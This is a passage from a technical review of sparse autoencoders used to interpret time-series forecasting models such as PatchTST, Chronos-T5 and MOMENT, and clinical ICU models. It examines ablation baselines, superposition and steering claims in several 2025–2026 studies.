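where all variables share the dictionary *D*, and only tokens of variable *v* can use the private dictionary *D*ᵥ. In the PatchTST experiments, Liu and Xie request 1,792 shared features and 256 private ones for each variable. Both parts of the code are gated, so that the strengths can follow quantities such as slope without shrinkage.

The penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens *p* and *p* + 1 is the average of

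*w* · ‖*z*ₚ₊₁ − *z*ₚ‖₁, with *w* = exp(−distance² / 2).

Here *z* is the whole code, both shared and private parts, and the distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two normalised segments. A distance of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.88, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14, so the code can change when the series does. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where the signal along a feature's direction outlasts the token that activated it and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

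The distance compares segments point by point, so a regular cycle can count as a change. PatchTST's segments usually start 8 steps apart. In hourly data, that is a third of a daily cycle, so two neighbouring segments of a pure daily wave have an average squared distance of 3 and a weight of about 0.22. In 15-minute data, 8 steps are two hours, and the weight is about 0.87. The penalty would therefore be about four times as strong on the 15-minute ETTm1 dataset as on the hourly ETTh1 dataset for the same daily wave.

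After this training, Liu and Xie fine-tune the SAE briefly to preserve the model's forecasts. If *f* stands for the rest of the frozen forecaster, they add

0.1 · MSE(*f*(*x̂*), *f*(*x*)) / variance of *f*(*x*)

to the loss.

The comparison covers TSAE and four other SAEs on PatchTST, each trained three times. The forecast error in the table is the difference between the forecasts from reconstructed and original activations, divided by the forecasts' variance and multiplied by 1,000. The motif correlation measures how well feature strengths track properties such as slope.

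| SAE | Forecast error: ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Motif correlation: ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAE | 5.10 | 2.70 | 5.00 | 0.541 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| L1 | 5.33 | 3.66 | 5.50 | 0.653 | 0.600 | 0.565 |
| Gated | 6.39 | 3.76 | 6.58 | 0.523 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| TopK | 10.84 | 4.56 | 8.02 | 0.622 | 0.498 | 0.598 |
| JumpReLU | 8.09 | 4.79 | 8.63 | 0.587 | 0.752 | 0.568 |

TSAE's forecast error is 4.3% below the next best on ETTh1, 26.4% below on ETTh2 and 9.1% below on ETTm1. It also reconstructs the activations with the lowest error. The lead on ETTh1 is smaller than the variation between training runs, which is about 0.25 for both TSAE and the L1 version.

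The comparison also favours TSAE because only TSAE is fine-tuned directly on forecast error, and because it has more features than the other SAEs. With seven variables, it has 1,792 shared features and 256 private features per variable, for a total of 3,584, against 2,048 for the others. Fine-tuning the L1 version in the same way would show how much of the lead comes from TSAE's structure. The plain L1 version comes second on all three datasets and TopK does poorly, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found in language models. The large number of active features may be the reason, since TopK was designed for much sparser codes.

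TSAE doesn't have the highest motif correlation on any of the three datasets. Its calibration error (the misfit between strengths and the best-matching motif) is also higher than the L1 version's on ETTh1 and ETTm1, and higher than JumpReLU's on ETTh2. TSAE has the highest selectivity only on ETTh1, where 8% of its features are dead, compared with none for the L1 version. An SAE known to shrink strengths can still have a higher motif correlation than a gated design, because correlation doesn't detect the simplest kind of shrinkage, which subtracts a constant and which gating is supposed to prevent. For example, strengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 correlate perfectly with true values of 1, 2 and 3.

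The advantage also depends on the forecaster. On iTransformer, TSAE again had the lowest forecast error (3.01, against 3.20 for the gated SAE). On DLinear, the one-layer linear model, the gated SAE had a lower error than TSAE (6.88 against 7.91) but used more active features (314 against 215).

TSAE's features switch on and off less often between neighbouring tokens than those of any other SAE in the comparison. On ETTh1 its switching rate is 0.073, compared with 0.143 for the next best. The continuity penalty seems to contribute little to this. Raising it from zero to its final setting lowered the rate by 7% in one test, but the number of active features also fell by 9%, so there were fewer to switch. Removing the private dictionaries had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 0.086 to 0.145. However, Liu and Xie note that the scale of this measure depends on the width of the dictionary.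 If they divide by all 3,584 features, the total includes the private features of the other six variables, which can never switch on for a given token. Including them would be enough to explain the difference.

A fairer test keeps only each token's 24 strongest features and measures how many of them neighbouring tokens share. The overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) was 0.257 for TSAE and 0.184 for the L1 version on ETTh1, 0.676 and 0.456 on ETTh2, and 0.540 and 0.424 on ETTm1. TSAE is more stable by this measure too, but the comparison uses one training run, and the L1 version was the baseline that switched most in the main results.

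### Six checks on a feature

Liu and Xie pair the SAE with an evaluation protocol, TSEVAL, because a feature can pass one test and fail another. For example, a feature's strength may closely follow the slope even though the feature has no effect on the output head's predictions.

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How close is the reconstruction to the original activation? |
| Coherence | Is the feature active in consistent variables and situations? |
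| Calibration | Does its strength follow a motif measured in the raw series? |
| Forecast sensitivity | Does removing the feature change the forecast error? |
| Hidden-state control | Does removing the same vector from the original activation have a similar effect? |
| Input baselines | Does the feature add anything to saliency maps, or to hiding parts of the input? |

The fourth part depends on the choice of reference run. Liu and Xie reconstruct the activation twice, once with every feature and once without feature *i*, and compare the two forecast errors:

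effect of *i* = error(reconstruction without *i*) − error(full reconstruction).

Suppose the original model has an error of 10, the full reconstruction raises it to 13, and removing one feature from the reconstruction raises it to 13.2. The feature's effect is the 0.2 increase over the full reconstruction. Comparing the last run with the original model would give 3.2, nearly all of it from the SAE's reconstruction error, and would make every feature in the dictionary look important. The fifth part avoids the reconstruction error by subtracting the feature's vector from the original activation.

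In a case study, Liu and Xie removed features that track a motif and measured how much the forecast changed. They then did the same with control features, which track motifs less well but are active about as often. Removing the shared features changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on ETTh1 but only 1.06 on ETTh2 and 1.30 on ETTm1. They did not match the controls by activation strength, so part of the difference may come from removing a longer vector. They also tested each feature on only 12 of its strongest examples.

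### Clinical features with variables and time windows

Intensive care records make features even harder to name because they contain more than 130 variables measured at irregular times. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (November 2026), Yeo, Kang and colleagues limit each feature to a few variables and a few stretches of time, so that a reader knows which parts of the record to examine.

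They first arrange a trained model's activations in a grid of 48 hours by up to 135 variables. If *h*(*t*, *v*) is the activation for variable *v* at hour *t*, the strength of a feature is

*a*(*t*) = ReLU(Σᵥ *w*ᵥ · (*h*(*t*, *v*) · *e*) + bias),

where the sum covers only variables measured in that hour, *e* is the direction the feature looks for, and at most five of the weights *w*ᵥ are above zero. A small network then places up to four windows, or "islands", over the feature's activity. Each has the form

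exp(−(*t* − μ)² / 2σ²),

with its centre at hour μ. If the width σ is two hours, an hour two away from the centre counts for 0.61 and one four away for 0.14. The decoder rebuilds the grid from the activity inside the chosen windows and uses at most three variables per feature. The dictionary has 1,280 features, and the SAE keeps 128 windows for each patient. A feature's variables are the same for everyone, but its windows move, so a feature for failing kidneys can be active early in one stay and late in another.

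The dictionary only learns to reconstruct activations, so Yeo and colleagues train a separate selector to find out which features matter for a prediction. The selector picks windows that reproduce the model's output.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on two databases from the same hospital, MIMIC-III with 28,626 stays and MIMIC-IV with 46,140. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week. To compare explanations, they replaced the measurements each method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable, and measured how much the prediction changed. A larger change means the method had found measurements the model relies on. TSR is the two-step saliency method of Ismail and colleagues.

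| Method | Discrete | Discrete, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Island SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| TSR | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The SAE comes first on four of the five models. On the fifth, STraTS, it does no better than attention. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the way STraTS averages its layers, so that an activation no longer belongs mainly to one variable. The four-out-of-five result holds for one reasonable test, but it changes with how they replace the measurements. When they delete the measurements, the SAE leads on only the two discrete models. When they substitute the typical value from the training data, it leads only on HyMaTE, by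 0.099 to 0.098.

Limiting each feature to a few variables makes the explanations accurate, since removing this limit lowers the score by 58–75%. The time windows hardly affect the score, but they make features easier to read.

A language model named the features from their main variables and the examples that activated them most strongly. It named one feature, with low carbon dioxide and a strongly negative base excess, "severe metabolic acidosis". Patients with this feature had 5.5 times the odds of dying. Its third variable is a type of insulin, which may only reflect that many such patients have diabetes. Four clinicians rated 30 of the names, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, although they often disagreed about individual names. They objected most to names that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for variables that can't distinguish between types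 of shock.

Feature names strongly influence how people and models judge explanations, and a fluent name can make an explanation more convincing without making it a better account of the model. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write explanations from either the SAE's features or integrated gradients. A second language model judged the SAE version better for its reasoning about clinical concepts in 33 of 50 cases and the integrated gradients version better in 15, and a panel of clinicians also tended to prefer the SAE version. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names, the SAE no longer had a clear advantage.

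Ablation gives more direct evidence. Yeo and colleagues took the 64 features selected for each patient and removed the 26 that the selector ranked highest. This changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when they removed 26 of the 64 at random. The SAE's reconstruction error contributes to both figures but not to the difference between them, so the selector's ranking reflects what the model uses.

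They also retrained the whole SAE with different random seeds and matched the features across runs. In 77% of matched pairs, the features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. Their activation strengths across patients were much less similar, with an average correlation of 0.41. Two training runs can therefore produce features that fit the same name but are active for noticeably different patients.

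## What sparse features do in pretrained forecasting models

A feature can have a plausible name and still make no difference to the forecast. In March 2026, Mishra tested this in Chronos-T5-Large by removing features one at a time and measuring how much worse the forecasts became. All 392 removals raised the error, and Mishra concludes that the model actively uses every feature tested. Judging by the published numbers, many of these increases may instead come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which copies activations imperfectly and may have added that copying error to every score.

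### Six dictionaries in Chronos

Chronos-T5-Large has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, which Mishra calls blocks and appears to number from zero. Mishra trained six SAEs on activations from about 100,000 windows of data. Five were trained on the residual stream, at encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23 and decoder blocks 11 and 23. The sixth was trained on the output of cross-attention in decoder block 11. Each SAE has 8,192 features, eight times the width of the activations, and a TopK rule keeps 64 of them for each token.

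Of the 49,152 features, 17.2% correlated well enough with a property of Mishra's synthetic series to get a label. The share was only 3.1% to 5.5% at the three decoder points and much higher in the later encoder:

| Encoder block | Active features | Labelled features | Upward level shift | Downward level shift | Seasonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 66 | 46 | 12 |
| 11 | 23.3% | 25.8% | 1,024 | under 10 | 45 |
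| 23 | 54.0% | 59.8% | 1,097 | 210 | 1,439 |

Mishra describes block 11 as a hub for detecting changes and block 23 as the layer with the richest set of concepts. But the share of labelled features follows the share of active ones almost exactly. A feature that never activates can't correlate with anything, so it counts as "unknown". So most of the encoder's unknown features probably activate rarely or never, and block 23 looks richer mainly because more of its dictionary is in use. The labelled share is slightly higher than the active share, perhaps because Mishra measured them on different data. At block 5, only about 390 features are active, fewer than the 1,024 dimensions of the activation they are supposed to expand.

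The close match also means that nearly every active feature got a label. Mishra doesn't state how high a correlation had to be for a feature to get one, but if almost all features pass the threshold, passing it is weak evidence that any particular label is right.

Block 11 also has 1,024 features for upward level shifts but fewer than ten for downward ones, although a block that detected abrupt changes in general should have features for both. Features for upward trends likewise outnumber those for downward trends, 220 to 16. Some of the 1,024 features may respond to high values rather than to steps, since a series stays high after an upward step. Testing them on a gradual rise to the same level would distinguish the two, because a step detector should not activate.

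### Removing features from the encoder

Mishra ran ablations on the three encoder SAEs, but not on the decoder ones. For each feature, Mishra set its strength to zero, decoded the rest of the code, put the result in place of the model's activation, and let Chronos finish the forecast. The score is

rise in CRPS = CRPS(feature removed) − CRPS(original).

The main runs used 256 windows from the ETT benchmarks of electricity-transformer data, with four sampled futures of 64 steps per window. They covered 64 features per layer, chosen by the size of their decoder directions. A larger run at block 23 used 1,024 windows, eight samples per window and 200 features. The total of 392 includes both runs at block 23. If both used the same ranking, 64 features are counted twice and the experiments cover 328 different features.

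In a second test, Mishra removed the features cumulatively, first one, then two, then four and so on. The last column gives the CRPS at the start and end of this test.

| Encoder block | Features | Mean rise | Median rise | Largest rise | Standard deviation | CRPS under cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
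| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

Mishra infers that the middle of the encoder matters most and that the final layer, despite its many labels, matters less. Removing 64 features from block 23 even improved the forecasts. Mishra suggests that these features help with other kinds of data in Chronos's pretraining set but make forecasts worse on ETT.

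### The missing baseline

An ablated run contains the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the effect of the missing feature. If "original" in Mishra's formula means an ordinary run of Chronos, without the SAE, then

rise in CRPS = cost of the copy + effect of the feature.

The first term is the same for every feature in a layer, so a large enough value would make every rise positive even if no feature had any effect. Mishra doesn't say whether the original score came from the ordinary activation or the SAE's copy, and reports no reconstruction error for any of the six SAEs. Readers therefore have to infer from the results whether the problem occurred.

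The larger run at block 23 gives the clearest evidence. Removing one feature raised CRPS by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across 200 features. Removing all 200 lowered CRPS from 3.59 to 3.58. If each feature contributed 2.37 and the effects added up, CRPS would have risen by 200 × 2.37 = 474.

A constant cost of about 2.37 for the copy would explain both results. The scores would then be roughly as follows:

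| Run | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Chronos | 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22 |
| SAE's copy, nothing removed | 3.59 |
| SAE's copy, one feature removed | 1.22 + 2.37 = 3.59 |
| SAE's copy, 200 features removed | 3.58 (measured) |

In that case, inserting the SAE nearly triples the forecast error, and removing a feature typically changes the error by a few hundredths. Some of the 200 features would have no measurable effect.

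Random noise can't explain the results, because it would have made about half the changes negative. One other explanation fits the averages but is very unlikely. The features could all be indispensable, so that removing any one of them does the full damage and removing the other 199 adds nothing. The cumulative curve would still be flat, because its first recorded point already has one feature removed. But all 200 features would then have to cause almost the same rise of 2.37 when removed, even though they are active at different times and supposedly stand for different things. Each token uses only 64 of the roughly 4,400 active features at this layer, so an average active feature is on for about 1.4% of tokens.

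Passing the activations through the SAE without removing any features, then measuring CRPS on the same windows, would settle what causes the increases. A CRPS near 3.59 would mean that the SAE's reconstruction causes them, and one near 1.22 would mean that the features matter. This full reconstruction is also the right baseline for each single-feature removal, and *TSAE* uses it.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by changing only the feature's own contribution to the original activation, as Cunningham and colleagues do in language models. A simpler check, which needs no change to Mishra's code, is to remove a feature that is inactive in every test window. Its true effect is zero, so any rise must come from the copy or from sampling noise.

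### Large effects in the middle of the encoder

The error added by the SAE's reconstruction cancels out when two features from the same layer are compared. At block 11, the largest rise, from feature 4616, is 37 points above the median, a gap that a constant error can't explain. The cumulative result at this layer also holds, because the runs at both ends of the curve go through the SAE. The CRPS rose from 2.61 to 25.32 between them, so the 64 features together clearly affect the forecast.

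That does not show that every feature matters. Ablating a feature raised CRPS by 1.26 or less for half of the features at block 11, and by 0.95 or less for half of those at block 5. Either figure could be mostly error introduced by the copy.

The largest effects are also hard to trust. CRPS can't be negative, so removing feature 4616 alone must have left it at 38.61 or higher. Removing 64 features left it at only 25.32, and since Mishra chose the features for both tests by decoder size, feature 4616 was presumably among them. If so, removing the other 63 as well reversed part of the increase. Block 5 shows the same pattern, with CRPS at 26.32 or higher after the worst single removal and 21.54 after removing all 64. Interactions between features could cause this, as could a few windows with extremely inaccurate forecasts, which can dominate an average based on four samples per window. Either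 way, 38.61 is a poor measure of the feature's importance.

The two runs at block 23 give more reason for caution. In the smaller run, the rises had a standard deviation of 2.07 and a maximum of 11.65. In the larger run, which had three times as many features and eight times as many sampled forecasts, the standard deviation was 0.03 and the maximum 2.44. The extra forecasts should reduce ordinary sampling noise by a factor of about 2.8, but the standard deviation fell by a factor of 69. Something else must have differed between the runs, and Mishra doesn't explain what. Mishra did only the smaller kind of run at blocks 5 and 11.

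The improvement from removing features at block 23 has the same problem. Mishra writes that the larger run confirms it, but performance stays flat in that run, so there is little need for the theory that these features interfere with forecasting on ETT data. The flat result also doesn't show that the final layer is unimportant, because the 200 features removed are less than 5% of its active features. Removing 64 features at block 11, a similar share of the active ones there, did great damage, so the contrast between the two layers may well be real. One could check this by removing random active features from each layer, matched for how much of the activation they account for.

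Mishra also concludes that Chronos forecasts more by detecting abrupt changes than by recognising cycles. The evidence for this compares whole layers. Block 11 has many features labelled "level shift", and removing features there makes the forecasts much worse. Mishra doesn't report the label of feature 4616 or whether level-shift features had larger effects than others. Comparing the effects of the 64 features by label would test the conclusion directly. The test should also include series with and without sudden shifts, since all the ablations used the ETT family of datasets.

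The SAE at block 11 reads the residual stream, so its features may come from any earlier layer, and these experiments don't show that block 11 itself computes anything important. The results can therefore be compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that middle layers are the easiest to remove. Deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds, while damaging the stream also destroys what earlier layers have stored there.

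In November 2026, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* adopted Mishra's stronger claim, citing the study as "revealing causal feature hierarchies" without mentioning the baseline. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Chronos's activations contain directions that correlate with shifts, cycles and volatility, and that some groups of features in the first half of the encoder have a large joint effect on forecasts of ETT data.

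### Features in MOMENT and other pretrained models

Two shorter studies also apply SAEs to pretrained time-series models. In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) report sparse features that align with coherent temporal patterns, and they call the work an initial step. The finding broadly agrees with Mishra's labels, but the evidence is observational and does not establish whether the forecast depends on the feature. The paper won one of three best-paper awards at the April 2026 TSALM workshop, *Time Series in the Age of Large Models*, according to the workshop's website.

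The workshop paper *TimeSAE: Mechanistic Interpretability for Time-Series Foundation Models* goes further by intervening on the model. It applies an SAE to the residual stream of MOMENT-1-large, an encoder-only model whose tokens are runs of consecutive points. A MOMENT feature therefore describes a stretch of the series in its context, whereas a Chronos feature is active on a single rounded value in its context.

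The three studies compare as follows. A dash marks what the abstract of a workshop paper leaves out.

| | Mishra | Divo and colleagues | *TimeSAE* (workshop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chronos-T5-Large | – | MOMENT-1-large |
| Location | Five points in the residual stream, one cross-attention output | – | Residual stream |
| Share of the code that is zero | 99.2% | – | 99.9% |
| Variance reconstructed | Not reported | – | 79% |
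| Meaning of features | Correlation with properties of synthetic series | Alignment with temporal patterns | – |
| Causal test | Removing features | – | Steering with single features |

The difference between the sparsity figures is large. In a dictionary of 8,192 features, 99.2% zeros leaves 64 active features and 99.9% leaves about eight. The percentage also depends on dictionary size. Eight active features out of 16,384 would give 99.95% zeros, but the description of each token would be no simpler. The number of active features is therefore more useful than the percentage.

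*TimeSAE* describes its reconstruction as highly faithful, with an R² of 0.79, which means that 21% of the variance in the activations is missing. Since √0.21 is about 0.46, the typical error is nearly half the typical distance between an activation and the mean. How much this harms a forecast depends on whether later layers use the missing part, which R² doesn't measure. Running MOMENT on the reconstructed activations and comparing its forecasts with the ordinary ones would measure the harm.

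The same baseline matters in steering. *SAIF* (2025) describes steering a language model by scaling a feature's direction *d* by a factor α and adding it to the SAE's output. The fair comparison is a run with α = 0, which still uses the SAE's output, rather than a run without the SAE.

*TimeSAE* reports that single features produce predictable, linear shifts in the forecast, and takes this as confirmation that the model represents concepts as directions. The conclusion doesn't follow from linearity alone. Almost any smooth function responds linearly to a small enough change:

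*f*(*h* + α*d*) ≈ *f*(*h*) + α*Jd*,

where *J* is the Jacobian. Take *f*(*h*) = *h*², which is plainly a curve. Moving *h* from 3 to 3.1 raises the result by 0.61, and moving it to 3.2 raises it by 1.24, almost exactly twice as much. A random direction in MOMENT should produce a linear shift in the same way.

Linearity is more informative if it holds over the full range of the feature's strengths on real data. Even then, random directions of the same length would be a necessary control. Measuring specificity would also help. If a feature represents trend, steering with it should change the forecast's slope but not its cycle, across many different series.

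*TimeSAE* also calls its features "orthogonal control knobs". This could mean only that the features' directions are at right angles, which is a weak finding because random directions in a space of many hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles too. It would be a much stronger finding if each feature changed a different aspect of the forecast. A table of how steering each feature affects every measured property of the forecast would show whether this is true.

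### A second method called TimeSAE

A different *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, ICML 2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but applies it to the input series rather than to the forecaster's internal activations. The encoder turns the input series *x* into a sparse set of concepts, and the decoder turns these back into a series *x̃*, which the method feeds to the forecaster. Because the method doesn't need access to the forecaster's internals, it can be used with models such as TimeGPT, which Oublal and colleagues could access only through an online interface. However, it would give the same explanation for two forecasters with the same outputs, even if their internals were entirely different.

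An ordinary SAE could reconstruct most of the series but lose the part that determines the prediction. Oublal and colleagues therefore add a training loss term that penalises the difference between the model's predictions for *x* and *x̃*. A second term trains the encoder to recover the right concepts from new combinations, and a third uses counterfactuals, which are series decoded after changing a concept.

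To test an explanation, they remove the concepts it marks as relevant, decode the rest into a series *x̃*⁻, and compute

faithfulness = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̃*⁻)‖²,

where *f* is the model. Higher scores are supposed to mean that the removed concepts mattered more. The comparison is with the untouched input, so reconstruction error can raise this score just as it can raise Mishra's.

There is some evidence that reconstruction error isn't the main source of these scores. If it were, removing the loss term that preserves predictions should raise the score, because the reconstruction would preserve them less well. Instead, the score fell from 2.12 to 1.31. This isn't conclusive, because the change in training may also have affected which concepts the method found. Oublal and colleagues report these figures for FreqShapes, a synthetic dataset, but the full method's faithfulness (2.12) and accuracy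 at locating important inputs (0.741) are identical to those they report for ETTh1, so one of the two sets may be mislabelled.

The method had the highest faithfulness in three of five tests, including both with PatchTST. CounTS, an earlier method based on counterfactuals, was slightly ahead in the other two. Oublal and colleagues also trained the method on ETTh1 and applied it to ETTh2. Its accuracy at locating important inputs fell from 0.741 to 0.641, while that of TimeX++, a competing method, fell from 0.719 to 0.628. It was still more accurate than TimeX++, but its accuracy fell slightly more, although they claim it loses less on unfamiliar data. Its faithfulness fell slightly less, by 0.03 compared with 0.05 for TimeX++.

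## Whether forecasting models use superposition

Mishra gave each SAE in Chronos eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The usual reason for using so many is superposition, the idea that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. In May 2026, Yıldırım looked for superposition in PatchTST and concluded that good forecasts don't require it. This conclusion may well be right, but the experiments support it less firmly than the abstract suggests.

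### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent three features: a spike, a level shift and a change of frequency. Only two directions can be at right angles, but the layer can spread all three evenly, 120 degrees apart:

spike = (1, 0), level shift = (−0.5, 0.87), change of frequency = (−0.5, −0.87).

If a token contains only a spike of strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). A later part of the model can read the features by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then replaces the negative numbers with zero, leaving the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If a spike and a level shift occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both are read as 0.5, half their true strength. If all three features occur at once, they cancel to (0, 0).

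Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, so that few are present at once. If each of the three is present in 5% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of tokens. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general hypothesis as

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where the number of features *m* is much larger than the number of dimensions of *x*, and most of the strengths *a* are zero.

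An SAE with only two features can't separate the three events in the example. If it learns the directions for the spike and the level shift, it can rebuild a change of frequency only by giving both a strength of −1, and an SAE's strengths can't be negative. With three features, it can rebuild each event from one active feature. This is why researchers use dictionaries with more features than the layer has dimensions. Enlarging the dictionary also tests for superposition, because a larger dictionary should reveal features that a smaller one merged.

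### Dictionaries of different sizes in PatchTST

Yıldırım trained a single-layer version of PatchTST once for each combination of eight benchmarks and four forecast lengths, from 96 to 720 steps, which makes 32 models. On the seven benchmarks that Nie and colleagues also used, the single-layer version's error is on average about 3.5% higher than their published results with three layers. The difference ranges from 2.6% lower on Weather to 16% higher on ETTh2.

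The SAEs use an L1 penalty and read the activations inside the FFN, just after its nonlinear function. Their dictionaries have 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the FFN has units. Yıldırım replaced the activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in forecast error. If superposition were strong, the largest dictionary should do much better than the smallest. The average absolute difference between the two was only 0.214% of the original error. When the sign of each difference is kept, the largest dictionary was ahead by about 0.13% on average.

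In a second test, Yıldırım took the ten most active features in each of the largest dictionaries and multiplied their strengths by five. On standardised data, this shifted the forecasts by a mean absolute difference of about 0.031, and by 0.061 at most.

### A flat curve where the layer hardly matters

A layer that contributes little to the forecast will give a flat curve whether or not it uses superposition. The paper's appendix lets us check this, because Yıldırım also set the FFN's activations to zero. The table averages the results over the four forecast lengths, and its last column gives the range of dead features on the test set.

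| Benchmark | FFN units | Error with FFN zeroed | Error with smallest dictionary | Error with largest dictionary | Dead features in largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 256 | +72% | +2.61% | +2.33% | 2–6% |
| Weather | 128 | +24% | +0.10% | +0.02% | 0–2% |
| Traffic | 192 | +18% | +1.76% | +0.99% | 0–66% |
| Exchange | 32 | +4% | +0.62% | +0.69% | 4–7% |
| Four ETT datasets | 32 each | +3% | −0.17% | −0.16% | 0–6% |

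On Exchange and the ETT datasets, which account for 20 of the 32 models, the forecast barely depends on the layer, so no dictionary could make much difference. The largest dictionary beat the smallest in 11 of those 20 cases, about what would be expected by chance. On the three benchmarks where the layer matters, the largest dictionary beat the smallest in 11 of 12 cases. The biggest gain was on Traffic at 336 steps, where the added error fell from 2.99% to 1.23%. These gains are small, and a larger dictionary usually gives a somewhat better copy even without superposition. Still, most of the models in the 0.214% average could not have shown an effect.

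Even where the layer matters, forecast error is an imprecise measure of how much it stores. In the Traffic model just mentioned, the smallest dictionary has an average of 0.3 active features per token. At least 70% of tokens therefore have no active feature, and the SAE replaces all of their activations with the same vector. This adds only 2.99% to the error, while zeroing the whole layer adds 12.3%. A rough approximation of the FFN's activations is apparently enough for the output head. Replacing the activations with their average would show how much their variation between tokens matters. In about half of the 32 models, the largest dictionary's reconstruction slightly lowered the error, so the distance between the original and altered forecasts would be a better measure.

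### Dead features and small effects

Only three of the 32 models have a large share of dead features, although the abstract says that large portions of the bigger dictionaries remain inactive. All three are on Traffic and have 55–66% dead features, compared with 7% or less in the other 29. Even the Traffic figures are hard to interpret, because Traffic at 96 steps has only 0.3% dead features. The dead features may come from difficulty in training the SAE. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dictionary size had no measurable effect on the error of its sparser SAEs, and suggests that dead features that never recovered could be the reason.

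The ETT models differ considerably from the abstract's description. Their FFNs have 32 units and their largest dictionaries have 128 features, of which at least 121 activate somewhere in the test set but only six to ten are active on a typical token. The reconstruction error is 27–48% lower than with the smallest dictionary. These results are what one would expect from a layer in superposition, which represents more features than it has dimensions and activates few of them at once. Yıldırım replies that the additional structure has no function, since the forecasts don't improve. That is a reasonable reading, but it narrows the claim from "no sign of superposition" to "no sign of superposition that affects the forecast".

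The effect of amplifying features is also larger than it sounds. On Electricity at 336 steps, it shifted the forecast by 0.061, nearly a quarter of the model's mean absolute error of 0.262. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the shift was about a twentieth of the error. Yıldırım doesn't report the effect of amplifying random directions, so there is no baseline for calling either shift small. Even a small effect wouldn't be evidence against superposition, because in a layer with many features, each one can have little influence on the forecast.

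### Where and how the SAEs looked

Yıldırım examined only one type of activation, the widest in the model, which has twice as many dimensions as the residual stream. The paper acknowledges that the pressure to overlap features should be weakest there, and treats the absence of superposition as informative for that reason. But this absence is weak evidence about the narrower parts of the network, whereas finding superposition in the widest part would suggest that the narrower parts use it too. The residual stream in the ETT models has only 16 dimensions, so looking for superposition there would be a stricter test.

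An SAE can also miss superposition that exists. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations by packing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. They found the common features and missed the rare ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. Yıldırım used a plain L1 design, not among these four, and checked that it behaved sensibly by training 256 SAEs with different penalties. But Yıldırım reports only the number of active features for these SAEs, so the flat curve is shown for only one penalty.

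### The debate over linear models

Yıldırım wanted to explain why simple models do so well on these benchmarks. DLinear beat several early transformers, and PatchTST then restored the transformers' lead, as Kim and Kim recount. Other researchers have since matched PatchTST with much simpler designs. One such design, FITS, has roughly 10,000 to 50,000 parameters and applies a single linear layer to the frequencies in a series. Both sides of the debate have mostly compared benchmark scores, while Yıldırım offers evidence from inside a transformer.

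According to this argument, the task involves few features because a single narrow layer is enough for a good forecast. A model with fewer features than dimensions doesn't need to overlap them, which is consistent with the SAEs finding little hidden structure that matters. The benchmarks therefore don't reward the complex combinations of features that transformers are good at, and a linear model can capture most of what there is to learn.

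The last step is the weakest, because a model can have few features that are all nonlinear. Kim and Kim make this objection, and point out that zeroing the FFN raised the error in most of Yıldırım's own models. Consider a feature that measures the size of the jump between two values *u* and *v*:

|*u* − *v*| = ReLU(*u* − *v*) + ReLU(*v* − *u*).

Two FFN units can compute the size of a jump, regardless of its direction, without being shared with other features. No linear model can, because jumps of +1 and −1 must give the same result and a linear function would give opposite ones. The absence of superposition is therefore evidence about how many features a layer stores, but not about whether a linear model could replace the layer.

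How much a forecaster needs nonlinear features probably depends on the benchmark. Yıldırım's ETT models hardly need their FFN, while the Electricity models rely on it heavily. But zeroing the FFN leaves attention, which is also nonlinear, in place, so the ETT results don't show that a linear model would do as well. A more direct test would fit a linear map from PatchTST's normalised inputs to its forecasts and measure how much of the forecasts the map fails to reproduce.

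### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

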